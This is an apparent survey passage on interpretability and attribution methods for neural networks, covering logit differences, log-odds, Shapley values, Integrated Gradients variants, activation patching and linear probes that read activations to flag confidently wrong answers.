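Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) test additivity more directly in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave the model Pythia-410M strings containing 200 letters, each B or C, and measured how the balance of letters changed the logit difference between two answer words. They estimated each attention head's contribution from its output alone, then disabled sets of heads together. Across 500 random sets for each way of ordering the letters, the summed contributions correlated with the joint effect at 0.84 to 0.92. Such sums are therefore a good guide to which sets matter more, although a high correlation doesn't show that they match the size of the joint effect.

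Other researchers use probabilities, sometimes for a good reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the probability of the wrong truth value from that of the right one. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses logit differences for the IOI task but probabilities for sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any ending above 41 is right. Adding the probabilities of all the right endings gives the chance of a right answer, but adding their logits does not, because the sum gives an absurd ending the same weight as a likely one. Adding up the probabilities of the right endings and of the wrong endings, then taking the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong, would keep the advantages of both measures.

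The patching score has another problem that a change of scale does not fix. It divides by the full effect, so it becomes unstable when that effect is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured how well circuits in GPT-2 small reproduced the whole model's preference for singular or plural verbs. Their error measure is 0 for a perfect match. For one sentence, it rose from 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections to about 80 with a larger one. Sentences with small full effects tended to have the worst errors, although the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller for them. Wu and colleagues used probability differences, but dividing a logit difference by a number near zero would cause the same instability.

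The name of a metric can also mislead. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a "log-odds ratio" adapted from a metric that compared two words after the same prompt. The adapted version compares the probability of one word after two different prompts, so it is a difference in log-probabilities and would flatten if the word became nearly certain.

### Choosing a rival

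The letter-counting experiment also supports the objection that results from logit differences depend on an arbitrary choice of rival answer. Li and colleagues first selected heads using the answers "various" and "successful", then repeated the search with other pairs. The overlap in the table is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Answer pair | Overlap with original heads | Effect removed by original heads | Effect removed by newly selected heads |
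|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 0.61 | 77% | 81% |
| A/B | 0.39 | 70% | 86% |
| cat/dog | 0.24 | 38% | 64% |

The original heads still mattered for "cat" and "dog", since random sets of heads removed only about 5 to 8% of the effect. But an investigator who started with that pair would have identified a substantially different set of important heads. None of these pairs contained a correct answer, so the choice of pair was more arbitrary than choosing "Rome" as the rival to "Paris".

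*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to the corrupted prompt, which often determines the rival answer too. Its alternative method ranks components by using directions shared by the model's gradients on several paraphrases of a prompt, so the ranking needs no contrasting prompt. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the components it ranked highest matched the known circuit. However, the paper's main test of the rankings still replaces activations with corrupted ones, so it depends on a contrasting prompt.

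Defenders can reply that naming a rival answer makes the question precise. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. It helps the model produce a name but not choose "Mary" over "John", so the logit difference correctly leaves it out. This reply works when the task supplies a rival, but it is weaker for open-ended text, where thousands of next words may be possible.

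Comparing an answer's logit with the average logit avoids having to choose a rival and partly meets the objection that a logit difference ignores third answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of the whole vocabulary. These averages give an almost impossible answer the same weight as a serious competitor. In the three-answer triage example, subtracting the mean logit gives the fever a score of +0.33 in both notes, although the fever lowers the probability of "immediate" from 0.981 to 0.952 in the second note. Log-odds get the direction right in both notes because they weight each rival by its share of the remaining probability.

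### Offsets that softmax training leaves open

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so training on that output can't determine the constant, which may even vary with the input. A classifier's last layer computes the logit of class $k$ as $w_k \cdot a$, where $a$ is the list of features from the rest of the network. Adding the same vector $v$ to every $w_k$ adds $v \cdot a$ to every logit. The predictions and the training loss stay the same, but an attribution of any single logit now includes the contribution from $v \cdot a$.

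Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, showed this with two final layers that make identical predictions. They used a grid of photographs from different classes and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. The share was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other.

They then trained last layers with binary cross-entropy, a loss that asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class. Each logit then passes through its own sigmoid, which makes it the log-odds that the class is present, and adding a constant to all of them changes the loss. The researchers kept the rest of each network frozen and compared the two losses. With layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a score backwards through the network, the grid score rose for all four of these pretrained ResNet-50 image networks:

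| Pretrained network | Softmax loss | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Two other methods, Input×Gradient and GradCAM, improved consistently only on networks designed to be interpretable. The new loss may also change the layer's weights in other ways, so fixing the offset may not explain all the gains. A useful control would be to subtract the average weight vector from a softmax layer, which would remove the offset without retraining. TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, centres the logits at zero by default.

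In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) add a second output layer to a trained image classifier. They copy the design of the original output layer, train the copy with binary cross-entropy and freeze everything else. The original softmax layer still picks the class, while the sigmoid copy produces a heatmap of the evidence. To test a heatmap, they keep only the regions it highlights and record how far the class score drops, so a smaller drop is better. On photographs of cars, the average drop for Grad-CAM heatmaps from the network VGG-16 fell from 56% to 10%, but the drop for a simpler kind of heatmap from the same network rose from 31% to 44%. At locating objects in ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM improved from 37% to 45% with VGG-16 but lost about a point with two other networks.

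The sigmoid branch has its own weights, so its heatmap shows which features that branch uses. The softmax layer makes the decision and may weigh the same features differently. To explain that decision, one can attribute a logit difference or the log-odds, computed from the softmax layer. The unknown offset appears in every logit, so it cancels in both.

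## The view that the comparison must change: paths, baselines and coalitions

In the triage note that reports the low blood pressure twice, deleting either line alone leaves the log-odds at 4.5. The change is zero on any scale, so rescaling cannot show how much influence the lines have. Some researchers therefore change the comparison, measuring each cue against a state in which the decision is still open, such as the note with neither line. Adding either line to that note raises the log-odds from 1.1 to 4.5.

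Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, explain the idea with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. Stopping either soldier alone doesn't save him, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither caused the death. Stopping both at once does save him, which shows that they caused it.

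### Shapley values for two redundant cues

The Shapley value applies this idea to every group, or coalition, of cues. With two cues, a cue's Shapley value is the average of what the cue adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. In the note with redundant lines, whichever line comes first raises the log-odds from 1.1 to 4.5, and the other then adds nothing.

| Order in which the lines appear | Added by "68/40" | Added by "severely hypotensive" |
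|---|---|---|
| "68/40" first | 3.4 | 0 |
| "Severely hypotensive" first | 0 | 3.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Each line gets a Shapley value of 1.7, whereas leave-one-out gives each line 0. The two Shapley values sum to the full rise of 3.4. But they don't show that the lines are redundant, because the two separate findings in the other version of the note each add 1.7 in either order and so also have Shapley values of 1.7.

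Telling the two versions apart still requires a note with a single cue and an output read in log-odds, because the separate findings also seem to overlap when the output is read as a probability. Changing the comparison therefore supplements the use of log-odds.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of cues, which means four runs for two cues and more than a million for twenty. Practical methods therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

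### Integrated Gradients and the flat part of its path

Integrated Gradients replaces the subsets with a gradual path. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and averages the slope of the output $F$ with respect to each feature on the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the total change in the output. This property is called completeness.

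Suppose we could fade in each of the two redundant lines from 0 to 1, and the log-odds were $1.1 + 3.4\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. This gives the right log-odds for all four real notes. In the full note, both slopes are zero. Along the path from the note with neither line, each slope is 3.4 until both lines are halfway in, and zero after that. Each line therefore gets 1.7, the same as its Shapley value.

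In this example the flat half of the path adds nothing to the scores, but in real networks it adds a lot. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* measured how much, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three image classifiers. The researchers found the point on each path where the logit of the labelled class had made 90% of its total change, then calculated separate scores for the parts before and after that point.

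| Network | Share of the path before the 90% point | Size of the late scores relative to the early ones | Similarity of full scores to early part | Similarity of full scores to late part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the late scores must sum to only 10% of the change in the logit. Individual pixels can still have large late scores, because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and these large scores appear as noise in a heatmap. The researchers also deleted pixels in order of score, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and compared the effects. On all three networks the early scores separated important from unimportant pixels best, and the late scores did worst.

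Softmax compression can't explain this result, because the study attributed logits. Attributing the probability might even reduce the noise, because the softmax multiplies the slope of the target's own logit by $p(1-p)$, which shrinks the contribution from the late part of the path if $p$ is close to 1 there. This contribution shrinks much less when the probability levels off at a moderate value.

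### Paths that follow the decision

The simplest correction is to stop at the 90% point. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, instead weight each slope by how fast the output is changing at that point on the path:

$$IDG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Where the output is flat, $dF/d\alpha$ is zero, so the slopes there get no weight. The method also takes more samples where the output changes quickly. In one example, it placed 31 of its 50 steps in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2. On ImageNet, its heatmaps outperformed those of Integrated Gradients and three of its variants in tests that insert or delete the highest-scoring pixels.

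Because of the weighting, the scores can be used as a ranking but not added up as amounts of log-odds. Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps completeness under the same assumptions as Integrated Gradients, but the formula's scores sum to the integral of $(dF/d\alpha)^2$, which generally differs from the change in the output. For the two redundant lines above, the formula gives 11.6 each, although together they raise the log-odds by only 3.4.

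Weighting also can't recover a feature whose slope is zero along the whole line. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) illustrates this with the function $y = \max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at the point (3, 3). On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to this point, $x_1$ always exceeds $x_2 - 1$, so $x_2$ never affects the output and gets no credit. Yet $x_2$ acts as a backup, since setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output only from 3 to 2, because $x_2 - 1$ is still 2.

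Their method uses the model's slopes to build a path. It starts at (3, 3) and lowers $x_1$ until both terms equal 2. It then lowers both inputs until it reaches (0, 1), where the output is 0. The output falls by 1 on the first stretch, and $x_1$ gets all of that credit. It falls by 2 on the second, and the inputs split that credit evenly, so each gets 1 more.

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Sum |
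|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, setting to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| IG² path from (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley values, setting to 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley values in the last row match the IG² scores without a special path, because they include the case where $x_1$ is absent and $x_2$ determines the output. Computing them takes only four evaluations for two inputs, but for a photograph with thousands of pixels, following one well-chosen path takes far less computation than calculating Shapley values.

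For images, IG² picks a reference image from another class and changes the original step by step so that its internal representation in the network moves toward the reference's. These successive images form the path, and the last one is the baseline. Zhuo and Ge scored heatmaps on ImageNet against ground-truth regions, where 1 is a perfect score. Integrated Gradients scored 0.536 with a black baseline and 0.666 with straight paths from images of other classes. IG² scored 0.805, so the choice of baseline and the shape of the path both seem to matter.

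Reveal-IG, a newer path method, gradually reveals information about the features. In the examples in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), most of its attribution falls inside the object's outline, while three older methods spread theirs into the background.

A heatmap that highlights the object is only weak evidence that it shows what drove the model's decision. *Feature salience* (2026) tested five attribution methods on classifiers whose training sets differed in whether a watermark predicted the class, appeared without predicting it, or was absent. All five methods gave watermarks high importance in every case, and their scores resembled those of a simple edge filter that uses no model. Attribution methods may therefore highlight an object partly because it stands out in the image.

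### Counterfactual inputs and named alternatives

The baseline also determines what an attribution measures. With an all-black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. In Zhuo and Ge's example, a photograph of a Doberman, the white background gets credit but the dog's dark coat gets none. A contrastive baseline, taken from a named alternative class, avoids this. When Zhuo and Ge explained a handwritten 5 against a 3, a 6 and a 9 in turn, IG² highlighted different areas each time, matching the strokes that would turn the 5 into the other digit.

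*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) takes an image of one class, generates a similar image of another class, and attributes the change in the classifier's answer to the differences between the two. In the triage example, the counterpart would be the same note with a normal blood pressure on both lines. Because both lines change together, the comparison shows their joint effect.

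A contrastive explanation can also compare the model's answer with an alternative while keeping the input fixed. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation gives most credit to "from", which comes just before the prediction and rules out verbs without "-ing". Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why it didn't choose "walking" highlights "stop".

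In the erasure version of their method, $q(y|x)$ is the model's output for word $y$ given the prompt $x$, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the prompt with word $i$ blanked out. The score of word $i$ for the target $y_t$ over the alternative $y_f$ is

$$S_i = \big[q(y_t|x) - q(y_t|x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f|x) - q(y_f|x_{\neg i})\big]$$

A gradient version uses the slope of $q(y_t|x) - q(y_f|x)$. Yin and Neubig tested both on sentence pairs where grammar determines which earlier word matters. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores generally picked out these words better than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random ones. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one.

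If $q$ is a logit, this score is the change in a logit difference, with the same strengths and weaknesses. It doesn't solve redundancy, because when two words supply the same evidence, blanking out one leaves both brackets at zero, whichever alternative the investigator names. Only a different reference input can reveal the words' effect.

Naming an alternative does correct another fault. Many attribution methods give nearly the same explanation for different answers, and such an explanation can't show why the model preferred one answer to another. *CASE* (2025) compared heatmaps for a network's first and second choices on the same image. On the VGG network, the two maps overlapped by more than half for most methods.

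### Saturated attention inside the network

Saturation also occurs in the attention heads of language models. A head gives each earlier position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. If one position's weight is close to 1, its score can change a lot with little effect on the weight, just as a logit can change with little effect on a confident output.

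Activation patching takes one run per component tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts by the slope of the output at the original activation.

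The estimate fails when that slope is misleading. Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two positions, and one position's score is 4.5 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.989. If patching makes the scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.489. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.011, so the estimated drop is 4.5 times that, or 0.049, about a tenth of the actual drop.

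Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each patch and using gradients only for the rest of the network. This adds less compute than two forward passes. In a test on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many of the important components that the original method ranked too low changed attention weights substantially, and the correction recovered most of them. A separate correction handles components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, which can also make an estimate far too small.

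Edin and colleagues derive a formula that separates compression from redundancy inside an attention head. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, $z$ the output logit and $g_j$ the slope of $z$ with respect to $s_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If $s_j$ is close to 1, every other weight is close to 0, so the sum is small. This is compression, and recalculating the weights corrects it. The sum is also small under redundancy, when several positions share the weight but carry the same information, because $g_j - g_k$ is then close to zero. With weights of 0.5 on two identical positions, suppressing one score moves its weight to the other, and the output stays the same. Recalculating the weights correctly gives zero here too, since patching one score alone has no effect.

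Edin and colleagues instead estimate the joint effect by flattening the attention weights while calculating gradients. This brings in positions that carry different information, so the terms no longer cancel. They found redundant attention in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and dataset. The flattened gradients estimated the effect of suppressing two scores together more accurately than ordinary gradients did.

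Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply Integrated Gradients to circuit discovery. Their method, EAP-IG, scores each connection between components by averaging slopes over five blends of the original and altered prompts. They tested its circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, replacing the activation of every connection outside the circuit with its activation from the altered prompt. On subject–verb agreement, circuits from the plain gradient method failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, while EAP-IG avoided this failure. On the IOI task with logit differences, however, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from direct patching quickly passed 80%.

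Researchers still use EAP-IG for this reason. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), for example, uses it because an important neuron can have a slope near zero when it is fully active. But EAP-IG's path can also saturate. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one connection in the IOI task and found slopes near zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They replaced the straight line with a path like that of IG² and report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful to the full model.

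The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares such methods by how much of the full model's logit difference their circuits recover, averaged over circuit sizes. In tests by Edin and colleagues, the plain gradient method scored 0.93, EAP-IG 1.56 and their own method, GIM, 2.13. A score above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so a higher score doesn't always mean they match the model more closely. On a measure of distance from the full model, GIM performed about as well as EAP-IG.

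GIM also contains two corrections unrelated to attention saturation, and these seem to account for more of its success. On yes-or-no questions with a small Llama model, GIM scored 0.69 on a measure of how well it found the important input words. Removing the attention correction lowered the score to 0.68, while removing the correction for layer normalization, a step that rescales activations, lowered it to 0.36.

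In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of components directly. At each training step they choose a random number $k$, keep mainly the top $k$ components, and replace the others with activations from another prompt. They then adjust the ranking to preserve the right answer. This produces nested coalitions, and stopping after one step would give a version of Integrated Gradients. Their method leads the benchmark's official ranking with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, probably in part because it is trained to maximize the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. On a measure that gives small circuits more weight, it beat Integrated Gradients in some settings and did slightly worse in others.

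This kind of ranking still treats redundant components differently from how Shapley values do. Once one of two duplicates is in the circuit, adding the other doesn't improve the answer, so the training gives no reason to rank it highly. This is useful for finding a small circuit that works, but it could mislead someone who wants to disable the behaviour and needs to know about both.

### Arbitrary baselines and unnatural inputs

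All these methods depend on a reference state, and changing it changes the scores. Suppose a triage note with a normal blood pressure on both lines has log-odds of −0.9. Compared with that note, the two low readings together add 5.4. If either one alone also adds 5.4, each gets a Shapley value of 2.7 instead of 1.7. Both values are correct, but 1.7 comes from comparing a low reading with a missing one, and 2.7 from comparing it with a normal one.

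Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a best baseline. They suggest that a baseline should belong to the alternative class, look like real data and resemble the input. These requirements rule out black images but still leave a choice of alternative. An investigator can justify that choice when it comes from the task, for example when a doctor wants to know why the model output "immediate" instead of "routine", but not when it is just the default in a software library.

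Another objection is that the comparison may use inputs unlike any the model encountered in training. The calculation with normal readings includes a note that gives 120/80 on one line and "severely hypotensive" on the next. Integrated Gradients uses blends of two prompts, and Hanna and colleagues point out that these blends exist only as lists of numbers, not as text. The path in IG² comes from the same kind of optimization that attackers use to fool classifiers, although Zhuo and Ge argue that its endpoint stays close to real images.

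The scores can depend heavily on such inputs. The formula $1.1 + 3.4\max(x_1, x_2)$ gives the same log-odds as the earlier one for all four real triage notes, but the two models would get different attributions. With this formula, if the path gave one line even a slightly higher value than the other, that line would get the whole 3.4.

Activation patching reduces this problem by taking its replacements from a run on a real prompt, though the mixture of old and new activations may still be unusual. For deleted words, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) builds on soft masking, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score instead of deleting the highest-scoring words. Huang and Chan found that soft masking favours methods whose scores are high on average, since those keep more of the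 text, so they rescale the scores to give every method the same expected share. This makes the comparison fairer, but the inputs are still unnatural because the masking rule sets the numbers for some words to zero.

They also run the test with attention weights either recalculated after masking or fixed at their original values. Fixing them prevents the model from shifting attention to a duplicate, so this version measures what the word contributed on the original run. Recalculating them measures what the model would do without the word.

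Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem that limits what any of these baselines can guarantee. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Such methods, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the output would respond to changes near a given input. The triage notes show a simple case of this difficulty, in which a Shapley value of 1.7 can belong to a line whose deletion lowers the log-odds by 1.7 or to one whose deletion changes nothing.

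## The view that monitors should read activations

The methods so far all explain a model's output, whether they express it as a probability, a logit difference or a change from a baseline. A confidence monitor instead looks for confident answers that are wrong. Some researchers argue that it should read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes before its output, because these may contain signs of an error that are missing from the output.

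### Evidence for an answer and evidence that it is correct

A language model computes thousands of numbers for every token at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 after each of its 32 layers. Suppose the triage model has a final layer of the same size. Write $h$ for its activations there, and $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ for the weights that turn them into the two logits. The log-odds of "yes" are then

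$$z = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})\cdot h$$

The log-odds depend on only one component of the 4,096-dimensional activations, the one along $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$. The activations can vary in the 4,095 independent directions at right angles to it without changing the log-odds or the probability.

Suppose a new note reports the same blood pressure of 68/40 and clammy skin as before. It adds that the nurse used a cuff several sizes too large, which makes readings too low, and that the patient had just come in from the rain. If the model gives these remarks no weight, the log-odds stay at 4.5 and the probability at 0.989, although "yes" is now much less likely to be right. The activations may still encode the remarks in directions that don't affect the output.

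A margin such as log-odds measures how strongly the evidence favours the chosen answer as the model weighs it, so it can't show that the model has weighed the evidence badly. Rescaling the output doesn't distinguish the old note from the new one, because both have the same log-odds. Calibration doesn't either, because if "yes" is right for 90% of the notes that get a probability of 0.989, it lowers the probability for both notes to 0.90. But researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on past answers labelled right or wrong. If oversized cuffs often went with wrong answers, the probe can learn to take them into account.

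This argument shows that activations can contain the missing information, but it doesn't show that a probe will find it. The network computes its output from the activations, so they contain at least as much information about errors as the output does. A probe trained on limited examples may still extract less than the output provides. The network also computes the activations from the text, so in principle a good enough classifier could find the same errors by reading the text alone.

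### How researchers train and score a probe

Most of the probes in this research are linear, and researchers train them in roughly the same way:

1. Run the model on many questions and save its activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over several tokens.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the formula below predicts the labels as well as possible.
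4. Repeat this for other layers and keep the layer that works best on questions left out of the fitting.
5. Test the probe on further questions.

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the predicted chance that the answer is right, and the probe is a logistic regression. A simpler probe, the mass-mean probe, sets $w$ to the average activations of one class minus those of the other. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also tried non-linear probes and found that linear ones consistently performed best.

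Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the probe gives two right answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

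AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and compression doesn't change that order on a yes-or-no question. A probe with a higher AUROC than the output probability must therefore be using information that the probability doesn't contain.

A probe detects what it was trained to detect, which may not be what a monitor needs. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five small language models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of one earlier step with a wrong one, without flagging the change. Linear probes distinguished the altered problems from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.98, while measures such as the entropy of the output (how widely it spreads its probability) stayed below 0.70. But the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the alteration would lead to a wrong final answer. Goel and colleagues had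 trained them to detect altered steps, so a probe trained on final answers might have done better.

### Probes on the most confident answers

The most direct test of probes against output confidence is in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026). They used 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters and five datasets of claims labelled true or false. After each claim, they asked the model "Is this claim true?" and recorded the probability of "Yes". They also trained mass-mean and logistic probes on final-layer activations to tell true claims from false ones.

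They then kept only the half of the claims on which the model was most confident, those where its probability of "Yes" was farthest from 0.5. The output should be most reliable on these claims, and a monitor that checks only the output would miss a wrong answer here. On this half, they measured how well the probe and the probability of "Yes" each ranked true claims above false ones. The probe's edge is its AUROC minus the AUROC of the probability of "Yes".

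| Dataset | Claims about | Confident answers that were wrong | Median edge, mass-mean probe | Median edge, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB | The sentiment of film reviews | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ | A passage of text | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth | Simple facts | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

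(The medians for Geometry of Truth are calculated from the results for individual models.)

On TruthfulQA, both kinds of probe beat the output for all 15 models. On every other dataset, the typical advantage was much smaller, and the mass-mean probe did worse than the output for some models. Gorbett and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the models were confidently wrong, since a probe can't add much when nearly all the confident answers are right. That doesn't explain the small advantages on RTE, which has the second-highest error rate. RTE has only 277 claims, so the probes may have had too few examples to learn from.

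The edges also varied between models. For Llama-405B, the largest model, they ranged from −0.02 to +0.06 across all the datasets, while on TruthfulQA they reached +0.44 for Gemma4-31B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because several much smaller models also had edges near zero outside TruthfulQA. Six of the 15 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the researchers turned this off. Those models' immediate "Yes" or "No" may be less reliable than the answers users would normally see, which would make the probes look better by comparison.

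Another objection is that the probes learned from labelled claims while the output had no training on the task. Gorbett and colleagues reply that training could not have helped the output, because it is a single number and any calibration that preserves order leaves its AUROC unchanged. They add that a classifier with more information about the output would effectively be a probe. This second reply is weaker, because a classifier that reads the question, the answer and the token probabilities needs no access to activations. A company could therefore use one to monitor a model it can reach only through an online service. The studies that include such classifiers find much smaller advantages for probes.

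The same paper tests whether reading activations makes a second model a more independent check on the first. When the outputs were adjusted to accept as many claims as the probes did, both models' outputs accepted the same 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for two mass-mean probes. But the two probes still tended to miss the same false claims, and their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors (0.28 against 0.25). The improvement came from each probe being more accurate.

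### Changing the stated confidence

In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a probe both to detect errors and to correct a model's confidence. Qwen3-4B attempted 5,000 mathematics problems and answered "yes" or "no" after each to whether it was confident. It said "yes" 97.5% of the time. The gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.665.

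They trained probes to separate confident wrong answers from confident right ones. In the early layers the probes were close to chance, but they improved toward the middle of the network. The researchers therefore read the activations at layer 18 and intervened in layers 19 to 22, at the tokens between the answer and the confidence statement. They multiplied the output of each attention head in those layers by

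$$1 + (g-1)s$$

where $g$ is a number learned for that head and $s$ is the probe's estimate that the confident answer is wrong. If this estimate is below 0.5, $s$ is set to 0 and the model runs normally. The intervention never changes the answer, which the model has already written.

| Where the researchers intervened in Qwen3-4B | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" | AUROC of the stated confidence |
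|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | – | 0.665 |
| The last token before the confidence statement | 82.2% | 10.8% | 0.903 |
| The five tokens before that one | 63.3% | 5.1% | 0.911 |

Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong. The intervention would withdraw confidence from about 164 wrong answers and 86 right ones at the rates in the second row, and from about 127 wrong answers and 41 right ones at the rates in the third. Which is better depends on how bad it is to miss an error compared with having to check a right answer.

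The results were weaker for Gemma3-4B, where intervening at the last token corrected 52.5% of the confident errors and intervening at the five earlier tokens corrected only 9.5%. The study also does not show that the intervention is necessary. A monitor could flag an answer whenever the probe's estimate exceeded 0.5, without changing the model. Li and colleagues compared their method with adding a fixed vector to the activations, which had almost no effect, but they did not compare it with this simpler monitor or with a classifier that reads the written solution.

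### Where probes add little

In code generation, output confidence has matched or beaten probes. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write a program by revising the whole text in several rounds instead of adding one token at a time. They compared programs that passed their tests with programs that failed on the same problem, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing hard problems. For the diffusion model DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and output entropy had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, the probe had 0.677 and the program's log-probability had 0.703.

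The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, so a difference of 0.004 means little. If anything, the method favours the probes, because Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported. They also tried to improve DiffuCoder's programs by pushing its activations in the direction the probe associated with success. The model solved 14 of 30 tasks with this change and 15 without it, while pushing in the opposite direction reduced the number solved to 5. A probe can therefore detect that a program is wrong without providing a way to fix it.

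Calibration can also remove most of a probe's lead. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares confidence measures by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. After calibration, the linear probe scored 0.184 and the best output-based measure scored 0.187.

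Question difficulty may explain a large part of what probes detect. A teacher who predicts failure on every hard question will often be right without looking at any student's work, and a probe can succeed in the same way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through its layers four times. The probe read activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated an answer.

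| Test | AUROC of the probe | Alternative without activations | AUROC of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, all questions together | 0.758 | Token log-probabilities | 0.515 |
| Second set, all questions together | 0.683 | Token log-probabilities and six facts about the question | 0.681 |
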